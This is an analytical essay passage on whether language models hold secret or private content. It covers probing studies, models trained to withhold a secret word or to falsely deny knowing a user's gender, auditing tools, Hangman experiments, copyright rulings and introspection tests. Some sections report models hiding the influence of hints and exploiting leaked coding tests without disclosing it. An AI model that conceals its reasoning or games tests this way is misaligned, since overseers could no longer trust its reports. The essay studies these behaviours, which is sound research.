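The example has eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The probability of generating an answer ranks three pairs correctly, the probability of "True" ranks five, and the probe ranks all eight. But a perfect K requires only that right answers score higher than wrong ones. The probe gave "Volvo Buses" a 47% chance of being right and "Volvo" only 8%, so it ordered the answers perfectly while rating each one more likely wrong than right. Most people would hesitate to say that a person with those estimates knew the answer.

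For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. Gekhman and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of your tongue. A person in that state usually recognises the word when someone else says it. In the experiment, the researchers supplied the right answer and the probe ranked it first, which doesn't show that the model recognised it.

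Someone outside the model can use the probe's information to pick better answers. When the probe chose among the sampled answers, average accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%, and it would have reached 32% if the right answer had always been among them. But a model holds content only if its own processing can use it. The best evidence that it can is the "True" score, which beat the other external scores in every test. A model can apparently judge some answers correctly that it is unlikely to give, so there is a reasonable case that it holds those facts. Where only the probe does well, the experiment shows that the activations carry information, but not whether anything in the network uses it.

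Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in a model's output scores. They asked a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, and the other half contained one change that made them wrong. The model answered "yes" every time, but a linear probe separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Subtracting the model's output score for "no" from its score for "yes" gave 0.89 without a probe. This difference tended to be larger for valid conclusions, but it was always positive, so the model always answered "yes". Moving the cut-off by the same amount for every question raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a version of the model with 8 billion weights, the probe's advantage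 over the output scores fell from 0.076 to 0.008.

A misplaced cut-off cannot explain what Gekhman and colleagues found, because shifting every score by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged. Model size doesn't explain it either, since their models were about as large as the one whose probe had almost no advantage. The tasks may matter more, because checking a conclusion against premises in the prompt is very different from recalling who released an obscure record.

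A more damaging finding from Villuri and colleagues is that, when models wrote their own answers, ten features of the visible text predicted whether an answer was right at least as well as probes did. A probe trained on questions about manufacturers might learn to favour answers that look like full company names, such as "Volvo Buses". Villuri and colleagues say earlier studies lack a control for this. Until someone runs such a control on Gekhman and colleagues' questions, the 40% gap may partly reflect what right answers look like.

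The test Villuri and colleagues propose can also give a negative result. They described an ant's moves on a grid and asked the model whether the ant would end up at a particular position. On long paths, both the probe (0.58) and the output scores (0.54) were close to chance, so there was no sign that the model had worked out the answer but failed to give it. On short paths, the probe reached 0.70 and the output scores only 0.59, which suggests that the model had partly worked out the answer.

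If only sampled text counts as output, a verdict that is in the scores but not in the reply is still unexpressed, though it is much easier to find than one that requires a probe.

### Models trained to keep a secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) studied models that withhold information by training some to act on a secret without stating it. One kind gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says the word. Another follows a coded instruction in its prompt, such as one to reply in Polish, without revealing what the instruction says. A third gives advice suited to a woman, or in another version to a man, but when asked about the user's gender, says it has no information.

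The word and the gender are lasting secrets because training put them in the weights. Neither the training text nor the prompts stated them, so the models had to learn them from hints or from advice that only made sense for one gender. To test whether the models could use what they had learned, the researchers asked the first model to choose any word and give hints about it, and asked the third new questions whose right answer depended on the user's gender. Both did about as well as ordinary models whose prompts stated the secret.

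Cywiński and colleagues conclude that the models are aware of their secrets. Their tests support only the weaker claim that the information guides what the models write in new cases. Training might have produced two unconnected habits, writing as if to a woman and denying any knowledge of the user's gender. The denial would then be false, but the model would not be making it to protect something it knew.

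In the main experiment, a smaller language model acted as an auditor and was told what sort of secret to look for. When the questions asked for the secret directly, the best methods let the auditor recover the coded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. In these two cases, the most successful methods used only the audited model's input and output text. Tools that read its activations also helped, but less. Nearly all methods failed on the secret word.

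The researchers explain that a model can refuse to reveal a secret without activating it. Anna can likewise say "I'm not telling" without thinking of the word "lantern". The tools therefore had no secret word to find in many of the refusals, although the model could still give good hints about it a moment later. An investigator who finds no trace of a secret during a refusal cannot conclude that the model has no secret.

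A study can also overestimate how well tools find a secret. In an earlier version of this one, tools that read activations did unrealistically well on the secret word because training on such narrow material had biased the models' activations towards it. The researchers corrected this by adding ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data. They also warn that secrets that arise during the long training of a commercial model may be more spread out, and so harder to find, than ones researchers add in a single step.

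All these secrets come from training or the prompt. If a model chose the word "lantern" during a conversation, the word would not be stored in its weights as a secret, and these examples do not show whether the model would retain it until the next turn.

### Hints that go unmentioned

Ordinary chatbots' written reasoning often leaves out something that influenced their answers, even though nobody trained them to hide how they reach those answers. In a typical experiment, researchers ask a model a question with and without a hint, such as a note that favours answer B. If the model switches to B with the hint, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint. Chen and other researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models often used such hints without mentioning them. Cywiński and colleagues cite a related finding from that work, that models exploited leaked test cases for coding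 problems without disclosing it.

*Lie to Me* (2026) reports how often twelve more models acknowledged in their chain of thought a hint that had influenced their answer. They did so in 69.7% of 10,276 such answers. The rate was 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, 74.8% for the older DeepSeek-R1 and 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash. A version of Claude Sonnet judged the reasoning for these figures, but a second method of judging put the average at 82.6%.

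The remaining cases need not be secrets, because a hint can influence an answer without the model representing that it did. If Anna chose "lantern" because there was a lamp on the table but never noticed the connection, she isn't keeping it from her friend. Similarly, a note that favours B might raise the score for B in the later layers without producing any state that represents the note as the reason.

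The model might also represent the hint's influence but not mention it, because no explanation includes everything. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful to a model's reasoning without mentioning the hint. If the hint led the model to consider B and the model then found good reasons for B, those reasons might be an honest but incomplete account. The paper also points out that mentioning the hint does little by itself to show that the model relied on it, since a model may reach its answer without using the hint and then compare the two.

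A model keeps a secret only if it represents a fact and something in its processing keeps that fact out of text where it would otherwise have appeared. In the hint experiments, researchers could look for one state that represents the hint as the source of the answer and another that prevents the model from writing about it. If disabling the second state made the model start to mention the hint, that would be good evidence of concealment. The models Cywiński and colleagues trained come closer to keeping a secret than the models in the hint experiments, because their training rewarded silence about one particular fact. But nobody has yet shown that the secret itself triggers the silence in those models.

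### Whether weights contain copies

A memorised text is easier to recognise than a stored fact, because anyone can compare it with the original. In November 2025, courts in Munich and London reached different conclusions about whether a model's weights contain copies of the works it learned from.

The Munich case concerned the lyrics of nine German songs, including the hit "Atemlos". GEMA, which collects royalties for musicians, had found that ChatGPT would reproduce them, sometimes exactly and sometimes with small changes. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), OpenAI argued that its models do not store particular training texts and that their weights reflect patterns learned from all the training data. The company also objected that ChatGPT only strings together the most likely words, so the same request does not always get the same reply (Meese, *Munich Regional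 Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, 2025).

The court decided that the lyrics were physically fixed in the models because people could get them out again. According to the law firm CMS, the court considered it irrelevant that the lyrics were present only as probability values spread over many parameters. The court's main evidence was that very simple requests, such as one for the chorus of "Atemlos", produced recognisable lyrics. It distinguished these requests from cases where users provoke an output, for which the operator might not be responsible.

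That distinction is about liability, but it also helps show what the weights contain. If a user pastes in most of a song and asks for the last line, the user supplies much of the information. If the user gives little more than the title and asks for the chorus, the words must come from the weights, unless the software looks the song up elsewhere.

In the London case, Getty Images alleged that Stability AI had used millions of its photographs to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. The court had to decide, among other things, whether the model was an "infringing copy" imported into the United Kingdom. According to Chambers' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty accepted that the weights did not store its pictures but argued that the model was an infringing copy from the moment it existed, because training had involved copying. In the High Court's *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025),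 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected that argument. Wiggin (2025) quotes her finding that "the Model itself does not store any of those Copyright Works".

Both courts could be right about the works in front of them, because a model could memorise some works and not others. The model in the Munich case could reproduce nine texts, while the claimant in the London case did not allege that the weights stored its pictures. But the courts seem to differ in principle. The London judge distinguished a stored copy from patterns learned in training, while the Munich court thought that learned patterns could themselves be a copy if they were enough to reproduce the text.

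The Munich court applied its view to music in July 2026, when it ruled largely in GEMA's favour against Suno, whose model generates songs. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which discard some detail from a picture or recording but preserve a recognisable version. According to the article, this directly contradicts the London ruling. Jakub Wyczik's guest post *Lost in (incidental) memorization* had already objected that the OpenAI judgment stretches the legal meaning of "reproduction" too far.

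None of these disputes is over. *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the German music site laut.de, says that the Suno ruling was not final and that the OpenAI case was still under appeal at the end of July. Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports on advice to the EU's top court that Google may have to answer for copyright infringement in what its Gemini chatbot writes. That opinion concerns what a model produces and does not settle whether the model's weights contain copies.

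Even if the Munich court is right, a model can store a copy of a song in its weights without holding the song's content. Copyright protects a song's wording, not its ideas, so the court only had to establish that the words were there in a recoverable form. A music player can play an MP3 of a love song without using any information about love, and a model that could only recite "Atemlos" would be in much the same position. There would be better evidence that the model held the song's content if it could describe what happens in the song, detect misquotations that changed its meaning, and use the same stored information each time.

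A ruling that the weights contain no copies would not show that they lack content, either. A reader can remember a great deal from a book without being able to recite a line of it, and reciting it by heart would not prove that she had understood it. According to the London judgment, Stable Diffusion's weights are the product of patterns and features learned from the training pictures. If those patterns allow a model to distinguish lanterns from street lamps and to draw a lantern that was not among those pictures, a representational realist would consider them a better candidate for held content than a perfect copy of one photograph.

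## Whether a model can keep a secret from one turn to the next

A chatbot's weights don't change during a conversation, so they can't store a word that it picks partway through. If the chatbot says "Got one" and then answers questions about the word, either the word reaches the later turns in some other way or the chatbot answers them without one.

### Twenty questions

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, think a chatbot plays twenty questions without keeping a secret object in mind. In this game, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. A person chooses the object at the start, but a chatbot only has to give answers that fit its earlier ones. If it has said that the object is alive and smaller than a cat, the object could still be a mouse or a beetle. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) compares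 this to a version of the game described by the physicist John Wheeler, in which the players secretly agree not to choose an object and each answer only has to fit the ones before it.

Shanahan and his co-authors suggest a test. Suppose the user gives up, asks for the object and is told that it was a mouse. The user then regenerates that reply, as many chat programs allow. If the chatbot had settled on a mouse, it should say "mouse" every time, but the researchers say it will sometimes name another object that fits its earlier answers equally well. Different replies show that no earlier state had fixed the object, although an earlier state could still have made some objects more likely than others. Identical replies are less conclusive, because the earlier answers may fit only one obvious object.

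Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, devised a numerical test. The model says it has thought of a whole number from 1 to 10, and the user asks whether it is 1. In separate runs, the user asks about 2, 3 and so on instead. If a player always chooses a number before the question and answers honestly, then

P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1

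because whichever number the player has chosen, exactly one of the ten questions names it. The researchers asked 17 models each question 200 times. For eleven models the sum was below 0.05, which means that they almost always said no. Huang and colleagues suggest that these models were responding to how unlikely any single guess is to be right.

However, a sum close to 1 is weak evidence that a model is keeping a secret. At a low temperature, one version of GPT-4o had a sum of 0.985, mainly because it said yes to 7 about 90% of the time, which could have been just a habit. At the usual temperature, its sum rose to 2.18 when the range was only 1 to 3, which is impossible for an honest player with one number in mind.

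Huang and colleagues also played a longer game with questions such as whether the object was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o lasted about 75 questions on average before contradicting itself, which they attribute to the lack of a stable hidden object. But when they told the model its object at every step and gave it the correct rankings by size, weight and other properties, it still contradicted itself in 72.5% of games. Most of the contradictions may therefore have had another cause.

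### The Hangman theorem

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, claim to prove that an ordinary chatbot cannot keep such a secret. In Hangman, the host chooses a word, and the other player tries to work it out by guessing letters. The proof uses three definitions:

- A public-only chat agent draws each reply from probabilities that depend only on the visible conversation.
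- An agent has hidden-state consistency if there is one fixed word for which all its replies are correct.
- An agent has public underdetermination if, until the rules of the game settle the word, the visible conversation always fits at least one other word.

The theorem is that no public-only agent can guarantee both properties. The proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose that the conversation so far fits at least two words.
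2. The user can then ask a question to which these words require different answers.
3. To be consistent, the agent must give one answer if its secret is the first word and the other answer if its secret is the second.
4. The visible conversation is the same in both cases, so a public-only agent has the same probability of giving each answer.
5. The same probabilities cannot make one answer certain in the first case and the other answer certain in the second.

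### A dictionary of two words

A simple program seems to refute the theorem as stated. Suppose the dictionary contains only "lantern" and "river", and the program always plays as if its word were "lantern". It starts by saying "Got one", which fits both words. When the user asks whether the word contains an A, it says yes, which leaves only "lantern". All its replies are correct for one fixed word, and the conversation fits both words until that answer. The program therefore has both properties, although it stores nothing between turns and works out its word afresh each time.

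The proof fails for this program at step 3, which considers what the agent must say if its secret is "river", because this program's secret is never "river". Baldelli and colleagues nearly make this point in an appendix, noting that a model that always chose the most likely token would arrive at the same secret every time it got the same prompt.

The proof does work for a host who tosses a coin before the game to choose between the words and keeps the result out of the conversation. When the user asks about the letter A, consistency requires

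P(yes | conversation, "lantern") = 1

P(yes | conversation, "river") = 0

A public-only agent has no access to the coin's result, so the two probabilities must be equal. The theorem therefore rules out a secret that can differ between two games with the same visible text.

Another program could toss the coin only when the user asks about the letter A, and then stick to its answer. Its conversations would look exactly like those of the host who tossed the coin at the start. To tell the players apart, someone has to rerun the game:

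| Player | Several continuations from the same "Got one" | Several new games with identical text up to "Got one" |
|---|---|---|
| Always plays "lantern" | Same word | Same word |
| Decides when asked | Word varies | Word varies |
| Chooses at the start and keeps a private note | Same word | Word varies |

A public-only agent can still vary its secret if it also varies its text. For example, a chatbot might work out "lantern" whenever it has opened with "Got one" and "river" whenever it has opened with "I've got one". The random draw that determined the opening would then also determine the word, and the user would see the opening without knowing which word it implied. Shanahan and his co-authors mention a deliberate version of this, in which the chatbot records its object in coded form in the visible conversation.

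The theorem also does not determine whether a model's activations contain a word. If the same text and weights produce a state for "lantern" on every turn, the model is still a public-only agent. Experiments are needed to measure how often models behave as if they had a fixed word.

### Forked conversations

Baldelli and colleagues tested four open models on Hangman and on a diagnosis exercise for students in which the model plays a patient with a hidden condition. After four turns, they copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch, they asked the model to reveal its secret. In each of the others, they asked whether the secret was a particular candidate. The five candidates all fitted the conversation and included the one the model had revealed. The model passed if it said yes to that candidate, said no to the other four, and had not given the secret away earlier.

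They ran the test 50 times for each combination of model, task and type of memory. Some versions of the models had only the visible conversation. Others kept all their hidden reasoning from earlier turns, or kept short private notes that a separate step rewrote after each reply. These are the pass rates:

| Model | Hangman: visible text only | Hangman: reasoning kept | Hangman: private notes | Diagnosis: visible text only | Diagnosis: reasoning kept | Diagnosis: private notes |
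|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 94% | 76% | 2% | 66% | 70% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 82% | 98% | 26% | 54% | 96% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4% | 94% | 92% | 12% | 16% | 18% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12% | 98% | 100% | 14% | 82% | 56% |

When the models had only the visible text, they failed in different ways. GPT-OSS 20B usually answered no to every candidate, including the one it had revealed in another branch. In Hangman, GPT-OSS 120B often answered yes to several candidates. Qwen3 32B tended to reveal the patient's condition. Some of these failures are weak evidence of whether the model had a word, since a model that strongly favoured "lantern" would still fail if it usually answered no to direct guesses.

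The models occasionally passed even though they had no private record to rely on. The researchers found that models repeatedly chose the same few secrets, such as "planet" for GPT-OSS 120B in Hangman and the lung disease sarcoidosis in the medical exercise. A model with a strong enough preference for one secret can pass by choosing it again in each branch, like the program that always plays "lantern". This may also explain why GPT-OSS 120B passed half of the medical tests with Mem0, a memory system that stores facts from the visible conversation. If so, a more demanding experiment would also check that the secret varies between games with identical visible text.

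The notes and the kept reasoning helped a lot in most cases, which is strong evidence that these models could play well once a record of their choice survived. Notes usually took up fewer than 100 tokens, while the kept reasoning took up about ten times as much space. But models that had to decide for themselves when to update their notes did worse, and Qwen3 32B did badly at the medical task even with either kind of record.

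### Reasoning that disappears between turns

The researchers also tried Hangman on commercial chatbots in November 2025. A summary of Gemini 3's hidden reasoning showed it choosing "GALAXY". When the user asked whether the word contained an A, the next summary gave the word as "JUNGLE", and Gemini answered no. Its first choice had appeared in its reasoning and determined that the board had six blanks, but the service did not pass that reasoning on to the next turn, so the model had to find another six-letter word.

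Removing a model's earlier reasoning from later turns was a common design. Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* explained in October 2025 that its service did this automatically. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes the same practice for a multi-turn conversation with GPT-5.5.

Some services now let a model use its reasoning from earlier turns. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, current Claude models can do this if the developer's software sends the reasoning back with the conversation. OpenAI offers a similar option for some models. So the same network can remember or forget its secret word depending on a setting in the software around it.

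For many tasks, it hardly matters whether a model's earlier reasoning is kept. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested small Qwen models on tasks that required tracking a changing situation. In a chat format, letting the models reason on each turn helped a great deal, while keeping their earlier reasoning helped less. Qwen3-8B wrote about 8,300 characters of reasoning per turn when its earlier reasoning was removed, compared with about 3,600 when it was kept. The visible conversation contained enough information to work out the situation again, but no one can recover the result of a private coin toss from a conversation that doesn't mention it.

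A model can therefore give a correct final answer without having kept anything from earlier turns. In another of Huang and colleagues' experiments, models had to think of four numbers, follow a series of instructions for rearranging and removing them, and end with a number that matched one they had set aside near the start. Most models nearly always failed without written reasoning, but DeepSeek-R1, which wrote out its reasoning, succeeded in all 150 trials. The instructions produce a match for any four numbers, so a model can choose the numbers when the last question arrives and then carry out all the steps in its reasoning. Huang and colleagues call this a workaround rather than a solution.

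Keeping the reasoning can even make conversations worse. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) compared versions of Qwen3.8-Flash that kept their reasoning with versions that didn't. On three of the four kinds of conversation tested, average results were lower when the reasoning was kept. Developers may therefore have good reasons to discard reasoning that a model would need to play Hangman.

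### Secrets that leak between characters

A model that retains a secret must also keep it out of replies that shouldn't reveal it. This is especially difficult in games and simulations where one model writes lines for several characters, because its input can include things that only some of them know. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a character who knows no Spanish and overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is in the warehouse. When a companion asks what they said, the character mentions a mirror and the warehouse.

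Zhang wrote each scene in two versions that differed only in the hidden object and its location. Each reply was then scored for its own version's fact and for the other's:

net use = (share of replies that mention the hidden fact) − (share that mention the other version's fact)

A character who suggests the warehouse without using the hidden fact will be right in one version and wrong in the other, so lucky guesses cancel out. Across eleven open models, net use of the hidden fact was 67 percentage points when the speech was in a language the character did not know and 72 points when the character could not hear it.

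Most of the models gave the right answer when asked, out of character, what the character could hear and understand. Even in scenes where they correctly said the character did not understand the language, net use was 68 points. Telling the models to write as the scene's author reduced it by only 6 points. Zhang suggests that models have learned from fiction to continue a scene from the point of view of someone who knows everything in it, because fiction often tells readers what characters fail to notice.

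Five of six commercial models rarely made the mistake. The exception, Claude Sonnet 5.5, had a net use of 26 points for unknown languages, which fell to 3 with more reasoning. A model that avoided the mistake in one format could still make it in another. Gemma-4-31B, for example, went from 0 to 62 points when Zhang changed only the layout of the information about the scene. The most reliable remedy was to remove from the model's input whatever a character could not perceive, which reduced the average from 61 points to zero across four kinds of hidden information.

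These results count against the idea that a chatbot's secrets belong to the character it is playing. In the story, the character does not know what the mechanics said, yet the information affects what the character says and looks for, and where. The model's input explains these replies more easily than the character's knowledge does. Zhang did not examine activations, though, so the study does not show how the hidden fact gets into the reply, or whether some models represent each character's knowledge separately but fail to use it.

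### Private notes and Otto's notebook

A chatbot that writes "planet" in its private notes and plays by them could be said to have the word in mind. Philosophers have debated a similar case since Clark and Chalmers (1998) introduced Otto in *The extended mind*. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to remember. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga wants to go too, and remembers the address. People would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

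Clark and Chalmers do not think that everything a person could look up is a belief. They count the entries in Otto's notebook as beliefs because he rarely acts on the matters it covers without consulting it, can use it easily, and automatically trusts what it says. He also consciously accepted each entry when he wrote it, but Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether that is necessary.

Private notes are always available to a model if the software includes them in its input on every turn. Researchers could test whether the model relies on them by changing "planet" to "puzzle" in the notes between turns. If it then answered as if the word were "puzzle", it would be relying on its notes much as Otto relies on his notebook. Clark and Chalmers make a similar comparison with a twin of Otto, who walks to 51st Street instead because his notebook gives that address.

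Unlike Otto, the model may not carry its own notebook. Anthropic returns Claude's reasoning to developers in encrypted blocks, which their software sends back on the next turn. Some models cannot read each other's blocks. If Claude Fable 5.1 chose "lantern" in its reasoning and Claude Opus 5.5 took over for a turn, Opus could not read that reasoning, but Fable could use it again when it returned. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto keeps his beliefs while he showers without his notebook, so a temporary gap need not matter. But Otto is the same person throughout, whereas it is unclear who would hold the belief while another model is answering. It might belong to Fable or to the whole service that runs the conversation.

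A more basic limitation is that Otto already has a mind. Brie Gertler separates the claim that tools such as calculators can be part of a person's thinking from the more contentious claim that particular beliefs can be outside the brain. Even if both are true, they show only that a mind can extend into a notebook. Searle could accept them and still say that a chatbot's notes mean something only to people, because the chatbot has no understanding for the notes to extend. A functionalist has less reason to object to counting the notes as part of a chatbot's mind, since the argument depends on what the notes do. On either view, the notes are sampled text, so their content has been expressed even if the user never sees it.

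### Does holding a thought require keeping it?

Clark and Chalmers distinguish occurrent beliefs, which are in use now, from standing beliefs, such as Inga's belief about the address before she thinks of it. Only standing beliefs need to last. When Claude silently settled on a sport just before naming it, the state had to last only long enough to affect the answer. So a model that forgets everything between turns could still hold content within a turn, and the failures at Hangman are not evidence against this.

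Saying "Got one" also suggests that later answers will depend on a choice already made. The program that always plays "lantern" answers consistently without meeting this condition, because its fifth answer comes from the same habit as its first, not from an earlier choice. Dennett might still say that it has a word in mind, since assuming so predicts everything it will say. A representational realist would ask whether the later answers use an earlier state.

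Researchers could test this by changing a model's stored activations at "Got one" from "lantern" to "river" without changing the text. If its later answers fit "river", the model would be using its earlier state, even though it could have worked out "lantern" again from the text. If they still fit "lantern", the model might be working out the word again each time, or the researchers might have left part of the original state unchanged. Huang and colleagues and Baldelli and colleagues tested only what models say, so their results can't show whether a model that answers consistently without notes is remembering a choice or answering from habit.

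## From whom a model's content is private

Anna only has to hide her word from her friend. A chatbot's word could be hidden from the user, who may see only part of the conversation, or from the developer, who has the weights and can record every activation. It could even be hidden from the chatbot itself, if its statements about its own states are no better than an outsider's guesses.

### What the text settles

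Engineers call a system observable if someone who watches its outputs can work out its internal states. A kitchen timer that shows the remaining minutes is observable, but one that only rings at the end is not, because until it rings, someone watching it can't tell whether it has two minutes left or twenty.

Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, asked whether language models are observable, in work that later appeared as *Observability of Latent States in Generative AI Models*. They prove that an ordinary transformer is observable if it has no hidden input. Its only input is a stretch of text, and every token it produces joins that text. Anyone who can read all the text therefore knows the whole input, and the activations depend only on the input and the weights:

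h = F(W, x)

The weights W and the text so far x determine the activations h, so the same conversation can't come from two different internal histories. The proof assumes that the software picks each token by a fixed rule, but this conclusion also holds under random sampling, because each sampled token is added to the text, where every reader can see it.

Most chatbots do have a hidden input, however. Developers usually put a system prompt before the conversation, a set of instructions that the user often can't see. If s is the system prompt, then

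h = F(W, s, x)

and the user knows only x. Suppose the system prompt gives the chatbot a secret word, which could be "lantern", "planet" or "river", and the chatbot answers every question correctly:

| Word in the system prompt | "Think of a word." | "Does it contain an A?" | "Does it begin with L?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| lantern | Got one | Yes | Yes |
| planet | Got one | Yes | No |
| river | Got one | No | No |

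After "Got one", three internal states fit everything the user has seen. If the chatbot then says that the word contains an A, two remain, and the answer to the question about L shows which one is correct. Liu and colleagues measure how much remains hidden as the size of the largest group of internal histories that produce the same output. In this game, that size falls from three to two to one, at which point the user can tell the histories apart.

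It fell much less in their experiments with GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B, two older models. They tested 100 one-token hidden prompts, using sentences from film reviews as the visible message. After up to 100 tokens of output, about 35% of the hidden prompts had still led GPT-2 to write exactly the same text, compared with about 20% for LLaMA-2. Users can learn more by choosing what they ask. When the researchers searched for the message that would reveal most about GPT-2's hidden prompt, the largest group of hidden prompts that produced identical text shrank to about 1% of the possibilities, though never to a single one.

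A hidden prompt that hasn't yet affected a model's output can still change it later. The researchers built one that didn't change the beginning of LLaMA-2's answer to a question about the dangers of language models, but later caused the answer to direct readers to a web link. They also prove that a model can be unobservable if it feeds vectors back into itself instead of tokens, as continuous-thought models do. A user who sees all of such a model's text may still be unable to tell which of several internal histories produced it.

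Liu and colleagues suggest, partly in jest, that a model with a hidden prompt has "feelings". The American Psychological Association defines a feeling as a "self-contained phenomenal experience". Liu and colleagues find the association's explanations of these terms inconsistent and simplify the definition to cover any hidden sequence of states that an input or an earlier state evokes. A slot machine with a hidden counter would come close to meeting this definition. The definition also leaves out what it is like to have a feeling, which is what most people want to know about.

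### Recomputing a state and understanding it

Even if a model's text fixes its activations, a reader needs the model's weights to work out what those activations are. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models secret, so a user of one of those models could see every word of a conversation and still be unable to compute the activations. Someone who downloads an open model such as Gemma has the weights and can compute all of its activations from the text.

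Hidden working text has much the same effect as a hidden system prompt, since many different drafts could lead to the same visible "Got one". Unlike a system prompt, the draft depends partly on chance. If the service deletes a draft that contained "lantern", no one can access the word, including the developer and the chatbot.

A developer who has kept everything and can reproduce every number in a network may still not know what the numbers represent. Interpretability tools help, but the Jacobian lens shows little of interest in the early layers, and the sentences that some decoders produce contain made-up details.

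Where the tools do work, a developer may be able to read something that the user can't. In one experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a user asks a Claude model to think of an item from some category and not to reveal it yet. On seven such prompts, the item the model eventually named was typically at or near the top of the lens's list while the model was still reading the request. This was usually not so for the base model, which had learned to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant. Seven prompts is a small sample, and a model with a strong favourite would show the same pattern. The result suggests that the model leans towards an item early, but not that its later answers depend on that early state.

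Another experiment looked for objections that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not voice. The researchers found out which of two outcomes the model preferred, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food, and then wrote the start of its reply so that it chose the other. Just after this choice, "BUT" appeared prominently on the lens's list. Yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option the researchers had picked, so a reader of the conversation would have seen no sign of an objection. Calling this an objection may overstate it, since a state that makes "but" more likely need not amount to disagreement. However, "BUT" was much weaker when the researchers made the model state a factual error or choose the option it preferred, so the state does seem related to the model's preferences.

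### Why nobody can do this with a brain

Scientists could work out almost nothing about the state of Anna's brain from her conversation with her friend. That state also depends on a lifetime of memories, how well she slept and what she can see from her chair, and nobody has a record of all that. Scientists also can't copy her brain as it was before the game and run it again, or replace "lantern" with "river" in it and see what she says. Researchers have swapped concepts inside Claude, an experiment that the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache call "a dream for neuroscientists".

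If scientists copied Anna's brain exactly and asked the copy to play the game, they might still not learn her word. Nerve cells are noisy, and a small random difference could lead the copy to choose "river". Running many copies would give the probability of each word, but the scientists would have to examine Anna herself to find out which one she chose. In a standard language model, chance enters only when the software samples a token, and that token records the outcome.

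This difference between Anna and a chatbot comes from how each works, not from what they are made of. Engineers could build a network that adds random noise in every layer and keeps no record of it. Nobody could then recover its past states from the weights and text, although someone who measured them at the time could still know them.

For functionalists and representational realists, human privacy differs from a chatbot's only in practice, because a good enough instrument could in principle detect whatever gives a brain state its content. The practical difference is still large, since Anna can count on her friend not having such an instrument, while a developer can replay a chatbot's conversation thousands of times with small changes.

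Frege would object that no instrument could give anyone else Anna's impression of how the word sounds in her head. Even a copy of her brain would have its own impression. This argument does not depend on brains being hard to copy. If a language model had experiences, an engineer who recomputed all its activations would not have them either. The ease of copying a model is therefore no evidence that it lacks private ideas in Frege's sense. Whether it has any depends on whether it has experiences.

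### Predicting one's own behaviour

Researchers can test whether a model has privileged access to its own states, as Anna has to her word, by comparing its statements about itself with other models' statements about it.

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour. For example, they might ask a model what the second letter would be if it continued some text. They also trained a second model on records of the first model's behaviour and asked it the same questions. The first model predicted its own behaviour better, even though the second was trained on the same kind of evidence about it. This advantage held on simple tasks but not on more complex ones.

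A model might do this by silently working out its answer and then picking out the second letter. Outsiders lack this method, since they would have to guess the answer. But by using it, the model would learn what it is about to do, which is different from knowing what state it is already in. Without knowing anything about her present thoughts, Anna could predict that she will say "ouch" if someone pinches her.

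Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald looked for privileged access in 21 open models and found none. Their *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) compares the probability each model assigns to a sentence or a possible next word with the model's answer when asked whether the sentence is grammatical or which word is more likely. If a model had privileged access to its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match those of a very similar model, but the study found no such advantage.

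The two studies are compatible, because Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves, while Song and colleagues tested models without such training. Song and colleagues' comparison is more demanding. A model may predict its own behavior better than a very different model can simply because the other model is so unlike it, and an outsider with a close relative of the model might predict that behavior just as well.

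### Injected thoughts

Another approach is to put a known state into a model and see whether the model reports it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for a report to count as introspection:

- The report is accurate.
- It depends on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different report.
- The influence is internal. A model that notices it keeps writing about the sea, and concludes that it has the sea in mind, fails this condition.
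- The model first represents the fact that it is in the state. A model that says "I am thinking about" and then blurts out "love", because researchers have stimulated that concept, fails this one.

Lindsey built vectors for concepts such as bread from "Tell me about" prompts, a method later used in the Jacobian lens work. Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its activations and asked whether it detected one. On some trials, Lindsey added one of the vectors while the model read this and answered. A trial counted as a success only if the model noticed the injection before mentioning the concept and then named the concept correctly.

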